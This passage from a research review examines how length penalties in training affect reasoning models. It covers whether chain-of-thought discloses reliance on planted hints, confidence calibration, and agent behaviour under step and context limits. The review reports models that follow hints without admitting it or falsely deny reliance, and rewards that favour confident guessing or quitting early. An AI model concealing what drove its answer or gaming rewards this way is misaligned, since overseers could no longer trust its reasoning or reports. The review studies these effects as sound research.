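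DeepSeek-R1's output mentioned the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The rate depends heavily on the hint. For a black square placed beside an option, R1's rate was only 25%, and when the user asked "Are you sure?", no tested model's rate was much above zero. Models also change 1–5% of their answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, so in some switches there is no influence to mention.

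Arora and Zanette ran a version of this test on their 7B models with 5,000 MMLU prompts. They counted an answer as honest about the hint if the chain of thought contained a word such as "Stanford" or "Professor".

| Model | Switched answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|
| Original R1-Distill-7B | 62.2% |
| α = 0.05 | 58.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 48.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 51.8% |
| α = 0.4 | 51.5% |
| Non-reasoning model | 30.1% |

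The paper concludes that more compression generally makes the reasoning less faithful, though still more faithful than a non-reasoning model's. The trend is not smooth, since the lowest score among the penalised models is at α = 0.1. If 500 of the 5,000 answers switched, chance could explain differences of up to about six points, but not the fall from 62% to around 50%. However, the table has no model with α = 0, so the fall may be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than the penalty.

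Feron and a co-author found the opposite. Both Qwen3-4B and the Nemotron model more often admitted to following hints when the penalty was stronger and when they had trained for more steps. The more a training run had shortened a model's responses to MATH problems, the more often it admitted to following hints on MMLU.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The results conflict mostly because the two pairs of researchers counted different things. Arora and Zanette counted any mention of the professor whose opinion served as the hint. Feron and a co-author counted a chain of thought only if an AI judge found that it said the answer depended on the hint. If a model mentions the professor's opinion, says it must think for itself and then gives the professor's answer anyway, only Arora and Zanette's method counts it.

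Suppose two models each switch to the hinted option 100 times. The original model mentions the professor 60 times but admits relying on them only 20 times, while the penalised model mentions the professor 50 times and admits reliance 30 times. Admissions can therefore rise even as mentions fall. Something like this happened when Feron and the co-author applied their stricter measure to Arora and Zanette's own models, and admitted reliance rose with the penalty for every type of hint.

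They also repeated the original measurement and got scores within the margin of error for all but one model. To do so, they had to try the hint at the start, middle and end of the prompt, because its position changed the admission rates considerably. Admission rates are therefore hard to compare unless the hint was in the same place. For their own experiments, they put the hint in the middle of the question, a more common position in earlier research and the one that changed the most answers.

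Admitted reliance is the better measure for someone overseeing a model, because they need to know what determined the answer. If a model mentions an influence but falsely denies relying on it, that may be worse than not mentioning it at all. But this stricter measure depends on how a judge interprets sometimes rambling text, and another judge might assess the same text differently.

Feron and the co-author therefore tried a second approach. After the model answered, they showed it its own chain of thought and asked whether the hint had significantly influenced its answer. They also asked it to confirm that it had *not* relied on the hint, so that a model that always says yes would score only 50%. Where the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the unpenalised one to say it had used the hint. This remained true when both models read the same chain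 of thought, written by the unpenalised model, so the difference did not come only from the text they read.

Neither measure shows how often a model follows hints. If a penalised model switched 200 times instead of 100 and acknowledged 30% of those switches instead of 20%, its unacknowledged switches would still rise from 80 to 140. This is plausible because the models Yang, Wu and colleagues tested followed misleading cues more often when a prompt cut their reasoning short.

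### No explanation for the rise

It is odd that a length penalty on mathematics responses affects whether the model discloses its use of hints, because the training problems contained no hints and the penalty applied only to correct solutions with nothing to disclose.

The rise in admissions of reliance on the hint can't be explained entirely by the penalty producing more short responses, which may already have been more candid. Feron and the co-author sorted Qwen3-4B's hint-following responses by length and found that, among responses of similar length, the models trained with a stronger penalty still admitted reliance more often. They also calculated how much admissions would have risen if the original model's admission rate at each length had stayed the same and only the mix of lengths had changed. For the most heavily penalised model, this left about 59% of the rise unexplained. The shift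 towards shorter responses may explain some of the other 41%.

The researchers also measured backtracking by how often the model wrote "wait" per token. Among control responses of similar length, those with more backtracking were more likely to admit reliance on the professor. The length penalty made such admissions more common even though it reduced backtracking on mathematics problems. On the hint questions, however, the penalised model backtracked about as often as the control overall, and more often in its shorter responses. The researchers speculate that a model sometimes resolves a conflict between its own answer and the hinted one by openly citing the hint, but they found no further evidence for this.

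Without an explanation, there is little reason to expect the same result in a larger model or under a heavier penalty. In every version of Qwen3-4B, admission was highest within the same range of response lengths and lower for shorter or longer responses. A penalty strong enough to push most responses below that range might therefore make the model less candid. Feron and the co-author couldn't test this, because shortening the responses much further damaged the model's abilities.

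## Calibration when models reason for longer or shorter

The best test of whether a length penalty damages calibration would be to train a model with and without the penalty, prompt both versions for confidence estimates with their answers, and compare their ECE. No published experiment appears to have done this. Feron and a co-author came closest. They compared penalised and unpenalised models in ordinary conversations and found little difference, but the models' responses did not include confidence estimates.

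Nearly all the evidence is indirect. Some researchers compare existing models that write long chains of thought with models that don't, and others change how long a single model reasons at run time. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

### Gains from longer reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest results in favour of longer reasoning. It compares six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models built on the same base models. Each model answered questions from six tests and rated its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

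Part of such a gain could come from higher accuracy alone. An overconfident model that always claims 90% confidence looks better calibrated if it gets more answers right. Yoon and colleagues therefore included two trivia tests, on which reasoning hardly affects accuracy. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 71.8% and an ECE of 12.9 percentage points, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 4.2 points. On another trivia test, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was seven points less accurate than the ordinary version but still better calibrated.

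The comparison between Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning is unreliable. The main results list the same figures for its reasoning mode as for a different model, QwQ, on every test, so one set was probably copied by mistake. This would otherwise have been the cleanest comparison, because the same model can answer in both modes.

Yoon and colleagues also cut each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and made the model answer and state its confidence at that point. As the reasoning progressed, calibration improved fairly steadily in the reasoning models but showed no consistent trend in the ordinary models. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its stated confidence rose when a supporting fact appeared in the reasoning, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when he was ruled out.

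But calibration did not reliably improve when the researchers made the model continue reasoning by adding "Wait" to the end of a finished chain of thought. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the quantity. This is mildly encouraging for length penalties, because it means some tokens contribute nothing to calibration.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that have the same base model but were trained differently afterwards. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter models. AIME here combines the 2024 and 2025 exams, SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts, and the last column gives the number of questions each model declined on SimpleQA and a second factual test.

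| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA ECE | Factual questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ordinary | 9.7% | 75.2 points | 62.3 points | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill, trained to imitate R1 | 65.7% | 24.0 points | 70.2 points | 76 |
| Skywork, R1-Distill plus reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 18.3 points | 62.4 points | 63 |

The large improvement in calibration on AIME from Qwen2.5 to R1-Distill comes mostly from higher accuracy. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 85% for Qwen2.5 and 90% for R1-Distill, so confidence did not fall. Skywork's average confidence was lower, at most about 70%.

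The results were worse on the factual tests. The two reasoning models almost stopped declining questions, and they got fewer than 4% right among the questions that only they attempted. SimpleQA's ECE covers only attempted questions, so attempting too many doesn't raise it if the model's confidence is suitably low. But the models were too confident on those extra questions, where ECE was 65 to 72 points.

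Zeng, Xuan and colleagues also sorted responses to science questions by length. Accuracy and confidence both fell as responses got longer, while ECE stayed roughly level up to 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly in the smaller models. Since hard questions lead to longer reasoning, this pattern can't show what would happen if training shortened the reasoning on a given question.

### What happens when the detours disappear

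In the experiment most like compression, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove one element at a time from the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then gave the edited reasoning back to that model and asked again for an answer and a confidence. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it removed detours such as alternative answers and backtracking, and kept only the steps that supported the final answer.

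The last column gives the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right scores 50%.

| Reasoning on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 4.2 points | 78% |
| Without hedges | 72.6% | 10.9 points | 84% |
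| Without detours | 73.1% | 16.1 points | 73% |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 15.0 points | 69% |

Removing the detours left accuracy unchanged but made calibration about as bad as with no reasoning. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the detours were unnecessary. This matters for length penalties because Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty removed most of the words that mark checks and new approaches.

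The loss from a real penalty could be smaller. The model received a one-sided argument from GPT-4.1, which gave little sign that the model had ever considered another answer. A model trained to be brief writes its own reasoning and could record a doubt in a few words. The experiment also tested only one model, although the result was similar on the second trivia test.

Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident, and ECE more than doubled, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. It almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right. That is an improvement for a user deciding which answers to double-check.

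Ordinary models can also become better calibrated by imitating a reasoning model, without further training. GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 points to 2.9 when Yoon and colleagues showed it three examples of R1-Distill's exploratory reasoning. Two other ordinary models improved by two to four points.

### Evidence that more reasoning raises overconfidence

In apparent contrast, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five tests.

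Averaged over all the questions, more reasoning effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. The exception was SimpleQA, where additional reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. Accuracy there rose slightly, but ECE rose by much more.

The evidence that models become more overconfident with more reasoning comes largely from questions that a model got wrong at every effort setting. On these questions, ECE rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude between low and high effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals the model's average confidence and can rise even if the model is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose a model's confidence is 60% on each of 100 questions and it gets 60 right. With more effort, its confidence rises to 70% on each and it gets 10 more right. Its ECE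 over all 100 questions is zero both times, but on the 30 it got wrong both times, ECE rises from 60 points to 70.

The finding still matters because a wrong answer is harder to spot when it is stated with more confidence, but it isn't good evidence that additional reasoning worsens calibration overall. More persuasively, Mei and colleagues also found that the proportion of very confident answers grew with reasoning effort, sometimes without a matching gain in accuracy.

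Calibration also seems to depend on how the model uses the extra tokens. The researchers gave a finished chain of thought to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws before stating its confidence. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from zero to 24,576 tokens. The model read 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and guessed whether the scientists had labelled each one low, medium, high or very high confidence.

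| Reasoning budget | Labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

The early gain is ten statements out of 300 and could easily be chance. The drop from the peak to the low point is 28 statements, which is harder to dismiss as chance, although the researchers chose both points after seeing the whole curve. Gemini also overestimated the scientists' confidence more as the reasoning budget grew, by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% at 384 tokens. A second test, on whether substances cause cancer, showed the same tendency.

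However, this task doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because Gemini never stated how likely its own answer was to be right. It could overestimate the scientists' certainty about the climate while being suitably unsure of its guess, or the reverse. Still, the result suggests that longer reasoning can lead a model to rate evidence as stronger than experts do.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) predicts that ECE first falls and then rises as a model reasons for longer. In this theory, the model commits to an answer early, and what it writes afterwards increasingly supports that answer, right or wrong. In the paper's measurements of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, ECE instead rose from 4.4 percentage points with no reasoning to 10.4 with a little, then fell to 5.0 with a moderate amount and 1.5 with the most.

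Even that pattern is weak evidence, because the test had only 47 trick questions and only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence. The figures also conflict. With no reasoning, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 49 percentage points, yet the reported ECE was 4.4. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy on the same data.

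### Three measures of confidence, three answers

Stated confidence is only one way to find out how sure a model is. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared three measures in vision-language models, which answer questions about images:

- the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer as it writes them
- the probability that it says "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct
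- the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one

They tested four models on four sets of questions, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The table shows how many of the four models were better calibrated, as measured by ECE, when they reasoned.

| Test | Answer probability | Self-report | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| General knowledge about pictures | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
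| Expert-level questions | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Mathematics with figures | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The same reasoning worsened calibration in 13 of 16 comparisons when confidence was measured by answer probability, but improved it in all 16 when confidence was measured by agreement. For InternVL3-9B, expected calibration error on the mathematics questions rose from 4.7 to 20.0 points by answer probability and fell from 17.9 to 12.5 points by agreement.

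Self-reports, the closest of the three to stated confidence, improved on the tests that need the most reasoning. They got worse on general knowledge, where reasoning also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Similarly, in text-only results from Mei and colleagues, calibration improved where reasoning raised accuracy and worsened on factual recall.

Welch and colleagues argue that answer probability performs poorly because the model usually states its conclusion in the chain of thought before the formal answer begins. After the model has written "so the vehicle is a fire engine", the words "fire engine" are almost certain to follow, whether or not they are correct. The probability then reflects agreement with the preceding text rather than doubt about the image.

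They tested this explanation by masking every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculating the answer's probability. This raised the score for how well confidence ranks answers from 0.14 to 0.48, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. With no reasoning, the score was 0.50.

A length penalty is unlikely to solve this problem, because even a short chain of thought contains its conclusion. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning averaged only about 49 tokens, yet its ECE, measured from answer probabilities, still rose from 19.9 to 27.0 points. Among responses with reasoning, longer ones had lower confidence even after Welch and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was correct, so length itself was not what raised confidence.

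Agreement has a different weakness under a length penalty, which may make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. This appears to have happened to Liu, Dong and colleagues' shortened R1-Distill-7B. Agreement works because an unsure model tends to give varied answers, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times looks certain. Measuring agreement also uses about ten times as many tokens as a single answer, which may deter a developer who is trying to save money.

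The wording of a model's reasoning may also affect its confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that predict how much probability a model gives to its chosen option in multiple-choice questions. Models tended to be more confident when their reasoning included phrases about the options, even some that sound hesitant, such as "option perhaps answer", and less confident when it included phrases about checking for mistakes. This suggests that a length penalty would raise confidence if it mainly removed the checks.

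Their evidence for causation is less convincing. Telling seven models to avoid the phrases linked to high confidence lowered ECE in six of them, but telling them to use those phrases lowered it in five, so something else about the instructions must have had an effect. Judged by ECE alone, Phi-4 mini improved greatly when told to use the phrases, from 28.5 points to 13.2, but its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 24.5%.

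### Why rewarding only correctness pays for guessing

Training adds a problem that run-time studies can't detect. The usual reward ignores the confidence a model expresses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this gives the same reward to a lucky guess as to a well-supported answer, and the same to declining to answer as to a confident error. Guessing can therefore increase a model's reward but can't reduce it.

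Adding a length penalty doesn't change this. Suppose a model can decline a hard question, guess quickly with a 10% chance of being right, or reason for 3,000 tokens with a 30% chance. The table shows the average reward for each option, and the last two columns include a penalty of 0.0001 per token.

| Response | No length penalty | Penalty on every response | Penalty on correct responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
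| "I don't know" (50 tokens) | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Quick guess (50 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.0995 |
| Reasoned answer (3,000 tokens) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 |

Guessing earns more reward than declining in every column. A penalty on every response also makes a quick guess earn more than a reasoned answer, but with correctness gating the reasoned answer still earns more. The reward never depends on whether the model says it is 10% or 99% sure.

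If anything, a length penalty slightly discourages a model from expressing doubt. Explaining a doubt in 20 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.002, but the explanation earns no reward to offset this. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO can magnify even such small differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that does depend on stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It then receives

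*reward = correct − (q − correct)²*

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting and other prediction work.

A wrong answer given with confidence *q* = 0.95 scores 0 − 0.95², or about −0.90, while a wrong answer given with *q* = 0.3 scores −0.09. If the answers were right, the first would score nearly 1 and the second 0.51. So a model with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.33 on average if it states 95% confidence, and 0.09 if it states 30%.

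More generally, the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right, *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that some other scoring rules fail. If they replaced the squared term with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome, an honest 30% answer would earn about −0.31 on average. A wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

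They took 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. One or both of the relevant paragraphs were removed from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

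| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar tests, accuracy | Unfamiliar tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

After training that rewarded only correctness, the model must have stated almost complete confidence in nearly every answer. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on HotpotQA (63% and 37 points) and to about 100% on the unfamiliar tests. Before training, its average confidence was about 93%. ECE fell on HotpotQA only because the model got more answers right, and calibration appears to have worsened on the unfamiliar tests. The model's confidence no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones on either set.

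RLCR corrected most of this miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics, ECE was 10 points with RLCR, compared with 26 under ordinary reinforcement learning. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers came fairly close to RLCR, with an ECE of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on the unfamiliar tests, but this method requires running two large models.

The comparison favours RLCR because the RLCR model practised stating its confidence thousands of times during training, while the model trained only for correctness never had to. Training a control model to state its confidence without rewarding honesty would show how much of the improvement comes from practice. The RLCR model's ECE of 21 points on unfamiliar tests is also still poor.

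Rewarding correctness does not always make calibration worse. Skywork became better calibrated than R1-Distill after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and a similar model trained on programming also improved on the reasoning tests. Both started from models that already wrote long, exploratory chains of thought, while Damani and colleagues started from a model that had only learned to predict text. This may explain the difference, but no experiment has isolated the effect of the starting model.

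A developer could subtract a length penalty from the RLCR reward, but this would not prevent under-thinking. With the same penalty on every response, the reasoned answer in the earlier example would earn 0.09 − 0.30, or −0.21, and the quick guess would earn 0.01 − 0.005, or 0.005. Guessing would still earn more, although the reward would now favour stating that the guess was only 10% likely to be right.

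### How a length penalty could affect calibration

A penalty can harm calibration even if it leaves the model's stated confidence unchanged. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on every answer, and it gets 80% of hard questions right. If shorter reasoning lowers that accuracy to 70%, ECE on those questions rises from 10 points to 20. On easy questions, where accuracy holds up, ECE stays the same. Under the stopping condition, hard questions should lose the most accuracy, so ECE averaged over a mostly easy test would hide much of the harm.

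It is harder to predict whether stated confidence would change too. Yoon and colleagues' experiments with edited reasoning suggest that it would rise if the model stopped considering alternatives. But Feron and a co-author found that their penalised model backtracked about as often as the control on questions with misleading hints, even though it backtracked less on mathematics. A model trained with a penalty on mathematics may therefore still raise useful doubts in other subjects.

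The size of any effect of length penalties on calibration is unknown, because studies that vary reasoning length only at run time don't measure whatever a model learns about expressing confidence when training rewards short, correct answers. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, which had no length penalty, changing how the reward treated confidence moved ECE on unfamiliar tests by 25 points. Isolating the penalty's effect would therefore require a comparison with a control trained without it.

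## Long agent tasks under limits on steps, time and context

An agent that repairs software or researches a question builds on the results of its earlier steps. If it misreads a test result on step 10, it may spend the next 90 steps fixing the wrong file.

Small checks can therefore make long tasks much more likely to succeed. Suppose each step goes wrong 2% of the time, and a 200-token check would correct half of those errors. On a single step, the check raises the success rate from 98% to 99%, a difference that most tests are too small to detect. Over 100 steps, if the agent can't repair any other mistakes, it raises the success rate from 13% to 37%.

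A token penalty could still train the model to skip the checks. On a single step, a check uses 200 tokens and adds 0.01 to the expected reward, so it raises the net reward if the penalty is below 0.00005 per token. In the long task, 100 checks use 20,000 tokens and add about 0.23, so they raise the net reward only if the penalty is below about 0.000012 per token. Finishing the long task typically earns a reward of 1, the same as answering a short question, while the total penalty grows with every step. A penalty that preserves checks on short questions can therefore be about four times too high for a long task.

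Training also gets little information about individual steps, because the reward usually comes only at the end. If one bad decision makes a 100-step task fail, training penalises the 99 good decisions equally. If every attempt fails, a reward for success alone gives the model nothing to learn from. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, had this problem when they trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal. They switched to partial credit, with 0.05 for each automatic check that the finished work passed. The resulting model completed 64.0% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 47.2% for an earlier run that rewarded only complete success. The two runs also differed in their starting models and training tasks, so partial credit may explain only some of the gap.

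Limits on context also create a risk that the agent will lose information it needs. Once an error message has left the context, the agent can't use it unless it noted the important part or can fetch the message again. It may also repeat something it has already tried, because the record of the first attempt is no longer in the context.

### Rewarding tool calls

A penalty on tool calls can reduce the cost of running an agent, but some developers reward them instead. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web. A sensible query often misses the relevant page because the page uses another name for the same thing, so the agent has to keep rewording its queries. Rewarding only the answer does little to encourage this.

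They therefore added a bonus for each tool call:

*bonus = answer reward × the smaller of (0.005 × number of calls) and 0.15*

A fully correct answer earns 0.9, plus a bonus that reaches its maximum of 0.135 after 30 calls. A wrong answer earns no bonus, however many searches the agent makes. This applies correctness gating to a bonus instead of a penalty, and it removes the incentive to search aimlessly on questions the agent can't answer.

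The bonus may have more influence than its size suggests, because this training method, like GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every answer in a group is right, the division magnifies even a small difference in the bonus. The same happens with length penalties, but here the effect favours longer searches.

Even so, the number of calls levelled off during training. In tests the agent averaged about 55 calls, well beyond the point at which the bonus stops growing, so the bonus alone can't explain why it continued. The agent also wrote less of its own text than the model it started from, about 6,100 tokens per task compared with 9,900, so rewarding tool calls is evidently compatible with shorter reasoning.

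Nong and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part of the method at a time. One cut the context limit from 128,000 tokens to 64,000. Another kept every tool result in the agent's context, whereas the full method keeps all the agent's reasoning but only the five latest tool results.

| Version | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 87.6% |
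| Full method | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 99.9% |
| 64,000-token limit | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 67.0% |
| All tool results kept | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |

Training under the tighter limit left the agent far less accurate than it was before training. At first its attempts kept running into the limit. Then its responses became much shorter, it made fewer tool calls, and its reward fell almost to zero. A developer who looked only at token counts might have mistaken this for greater efficiency. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from testing under the tighter limit, but the reward collapsed during training.

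In the last row, by contrast, the agent had more information because it kept every tool result, but it was less accurate, so removing old text can help. Every trained version included the bonus, so the effect of the bonus alone is unknown.

### Charges and limits on turns

Partial credit can also encourage an agent to work for too long, because another turn might pass another check. Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow out of control in early trials with a 27-billion-parameter model and tried several ways of rewarding shorter attempts. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, the number of turns still grew past 50 with no sign of levelling off.

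When the full-size T1 model was trained with no length penalty, its average number of turns rose from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. The early trials with a penalty used a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused their runaway growth, but it does show that subtracting a penalty can fail to shorten a task.

After reinforcement learning, T1 averaged 94 turns per task in testing, up from 32, but the extra turns were only partly useful. It completed 78% of the medium-difficulty tasks, up from 58%, but only 33% of the hard ones, up from 30%. On six tasks that it failed, it used between 164 and 473 turns before time ran out, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40 on the same tasks. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.6 Sol had a context limit twice as large and could reason at length before acting. Still, T1's long failed runs suggest that a more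 selective penalty could have removed some unproductive turns.

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, used penalties of this kind on an agent that researches questions about images. They deducted 0.1 from the reward for repeated or nearly identical searches, even when the answer was right. They also deducted 0.1 when a failed attempt stopped after fewer than three tool calls, to counter the incentive to quit early. A long search with varied queries incurred neither deduction. This seems a better design than a fixed penalty per call, although the experiments didn't measure the effect of the deductions.

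The same training run raised the maximum number of turns in stages, from 25 for the first five training steps to 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. The limit started low on the reasoning that a weak model loses track of the question early and then uses dozens of turns, each with a paid search or a page to process, on an attempt that will fail anyway. The average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first stage to 21.7 in the last five steps, so most attempts stayed far below the limit.

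In a comparison run that allowed 75 turns from the start, accuracy was at first about the same as with 25 turns, then declined. Tai and colleagues take this as support for raising the limit gradually. But the comparison run also kept using guidance from a stronger model, which the main run dropped after five steps. Accuracy also declined in another run that had a lower turn limit but kept the guidance for ten steps, so the guidance may have caused the decline in the comparison run. The staged limit certainly saved time early in training, but it is uncertain whether it also produced a better agent.

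A limit at run time reduced accuracy more clearly. On BrowseComp-V³, a difficult test of web research with images, the trained agent got 42.3% of questions right with up to 75 turns and 35.7% with up to 50. The turn limit may not explain the whole difference, because the higher figure comes from a check during training and the lower one from the final test, which blocked web pages containing the answers. The average attempt needs far fewer than 50 turns, but a minority of questions probably need that many, and a limit based on the average would cut those attempts off.

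A strict limit during training can work if the agent learns how to use its limited turns. *PACE*, a planning method unrelated to the shortening method of the same name, trains a seven-billion-parameter model to plan several moves at once and decide how many to make before looking at the result. The agent has a fixed number of planning rounds, and each counts as one whether the agent then makes one move or eight. If the rounds run out before the task is complete, the agent gets no reward for success.

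In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a box pushed into a corner can be stuck permanently. An agent that always makes four moves before looking can miscount and push a box into a corner before it looks again. The trained agent makes a risky push as a single move, looks at the result, and then makes a longer run of safe moves. In seven settings across puzzles, household tasks and simulated science experiments, it succeeded 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points more often than an agent using the best fixed number of moves, and it needed fewer rounds of planning.

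Both sides of that comparison used the same trained model under the same budget, so it shows that choosing when to look is better than looking at fixed intervals. It doesn't show that training with a limit is harmless, because a model trained without one might have solved more tasks. The experiment does suggest that an agent should reserve its checks for steps where a mistake can't be reversed, whereas a uniform penalty per step discourages all checks equally.

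### Folding finished work out of the context

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, let an agent decide for itself what to remove from its context. It works like this:

1. The agent plans in a main thread. When it reaches a self-contained sub-task, such as finding where a program loads its files, it opens a branch and writes instructions for that sub-task.
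2. Inside the branch, it searches, reads and runs commands, and can still see the main thread.
3. When it has finished the sub-task, it writes a short message with the result and closes the branch.
4. The software deletes everything the agent did in the branch and adds the message to the main thread.

In one example, the agent had to identify a research publication from a list of clues. It used four branches and about 107,000 tokens in total, but only about 6,000 remained in its main thread.

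The agent has to learn when to open and close branches. When it was rewarded only for solving the task, it tended to do token-heavy work in the main thread or continue with new work in a branch that should have ended. Sun and colleagues therefore adjusted the reward for individual tokens. If the main thread filled more than half of the context limit, they deducted 1 from the reward for each of its tokens, except in turns that opened a branch. They also deducted 0.2 for each token in a branch that a small OpenAI model judged to have strayed from its instructions, and 1 for each token in a failed tool call.

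The training software then limits the adjusted reward to between 0 and 1. A failed attempt already has a reward of 0, so the deductions can't lower it further. In effect this is correctness gating, so the agent can't gain by keeping its context tidy on an attempt that fails. A successful attempt with an overlong main thread loses all its credit, because the deduction is 1.

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model on research questions and software repairs. They compared folding with keeping the whole history and with summarising it whenever the context filled up. Every agent in the table was trained with reinforcement learning. The folding and summarising agents could hold at most about 32,000 tokens in context at a time but process ten times as many in total.

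| Agent | Context limit | Research questions | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 32,000 | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Whole history | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, reward for success only | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with the deductions | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The best folding agent correctly answered 12 more of the 150 research questions and completed three more of the 500 repair tasks than the agent with the large context. These differences could be chance, so the safer conclusion is that folding did about as well with a tenth of the context.

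The deductions had a much clearer effect on whether the agent finished within its limits. On research questions, the folding agent finished 81% of the time before training, 74% after training with a reward for success only, and 94% after training with the deductions. On software repairs, the figures were 78%, 61% and 96%. This is some of the best evidence that penalising context use during training can help with long tasks. The deductions penalise clutter in the main thread but let the agent do the same work elsewhere.

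The penalty didn't reduce the total amount of work the agent did. The agent made about 97 tool calls per software repair with the penalty, compared with 80 without it. During training, its output on hard research questions grew from roughly 100,000 tokens to more than 160,000. Each call does take less compute when the context is smaller, because the agent rereads less.

### Training on summaries

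Training is less stable when a model writes its own summaries, because they determine what it sees next. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a poor summary omits an important fact, the agent fails, and the resulting training update makes its next summaries worse.

Summaries had a separate reward, because their few tokens would otherwise have had little effect on training compared with the many tokens in the agent's actions. The reward was 0.2 if the agent used the summary and completed the task, and −0.2 if the agent wrote it before finding any information. This is a crude measure of quality, because every summary in a successful attempt gets the same reward, even one that left out something the agent then had to look up again.

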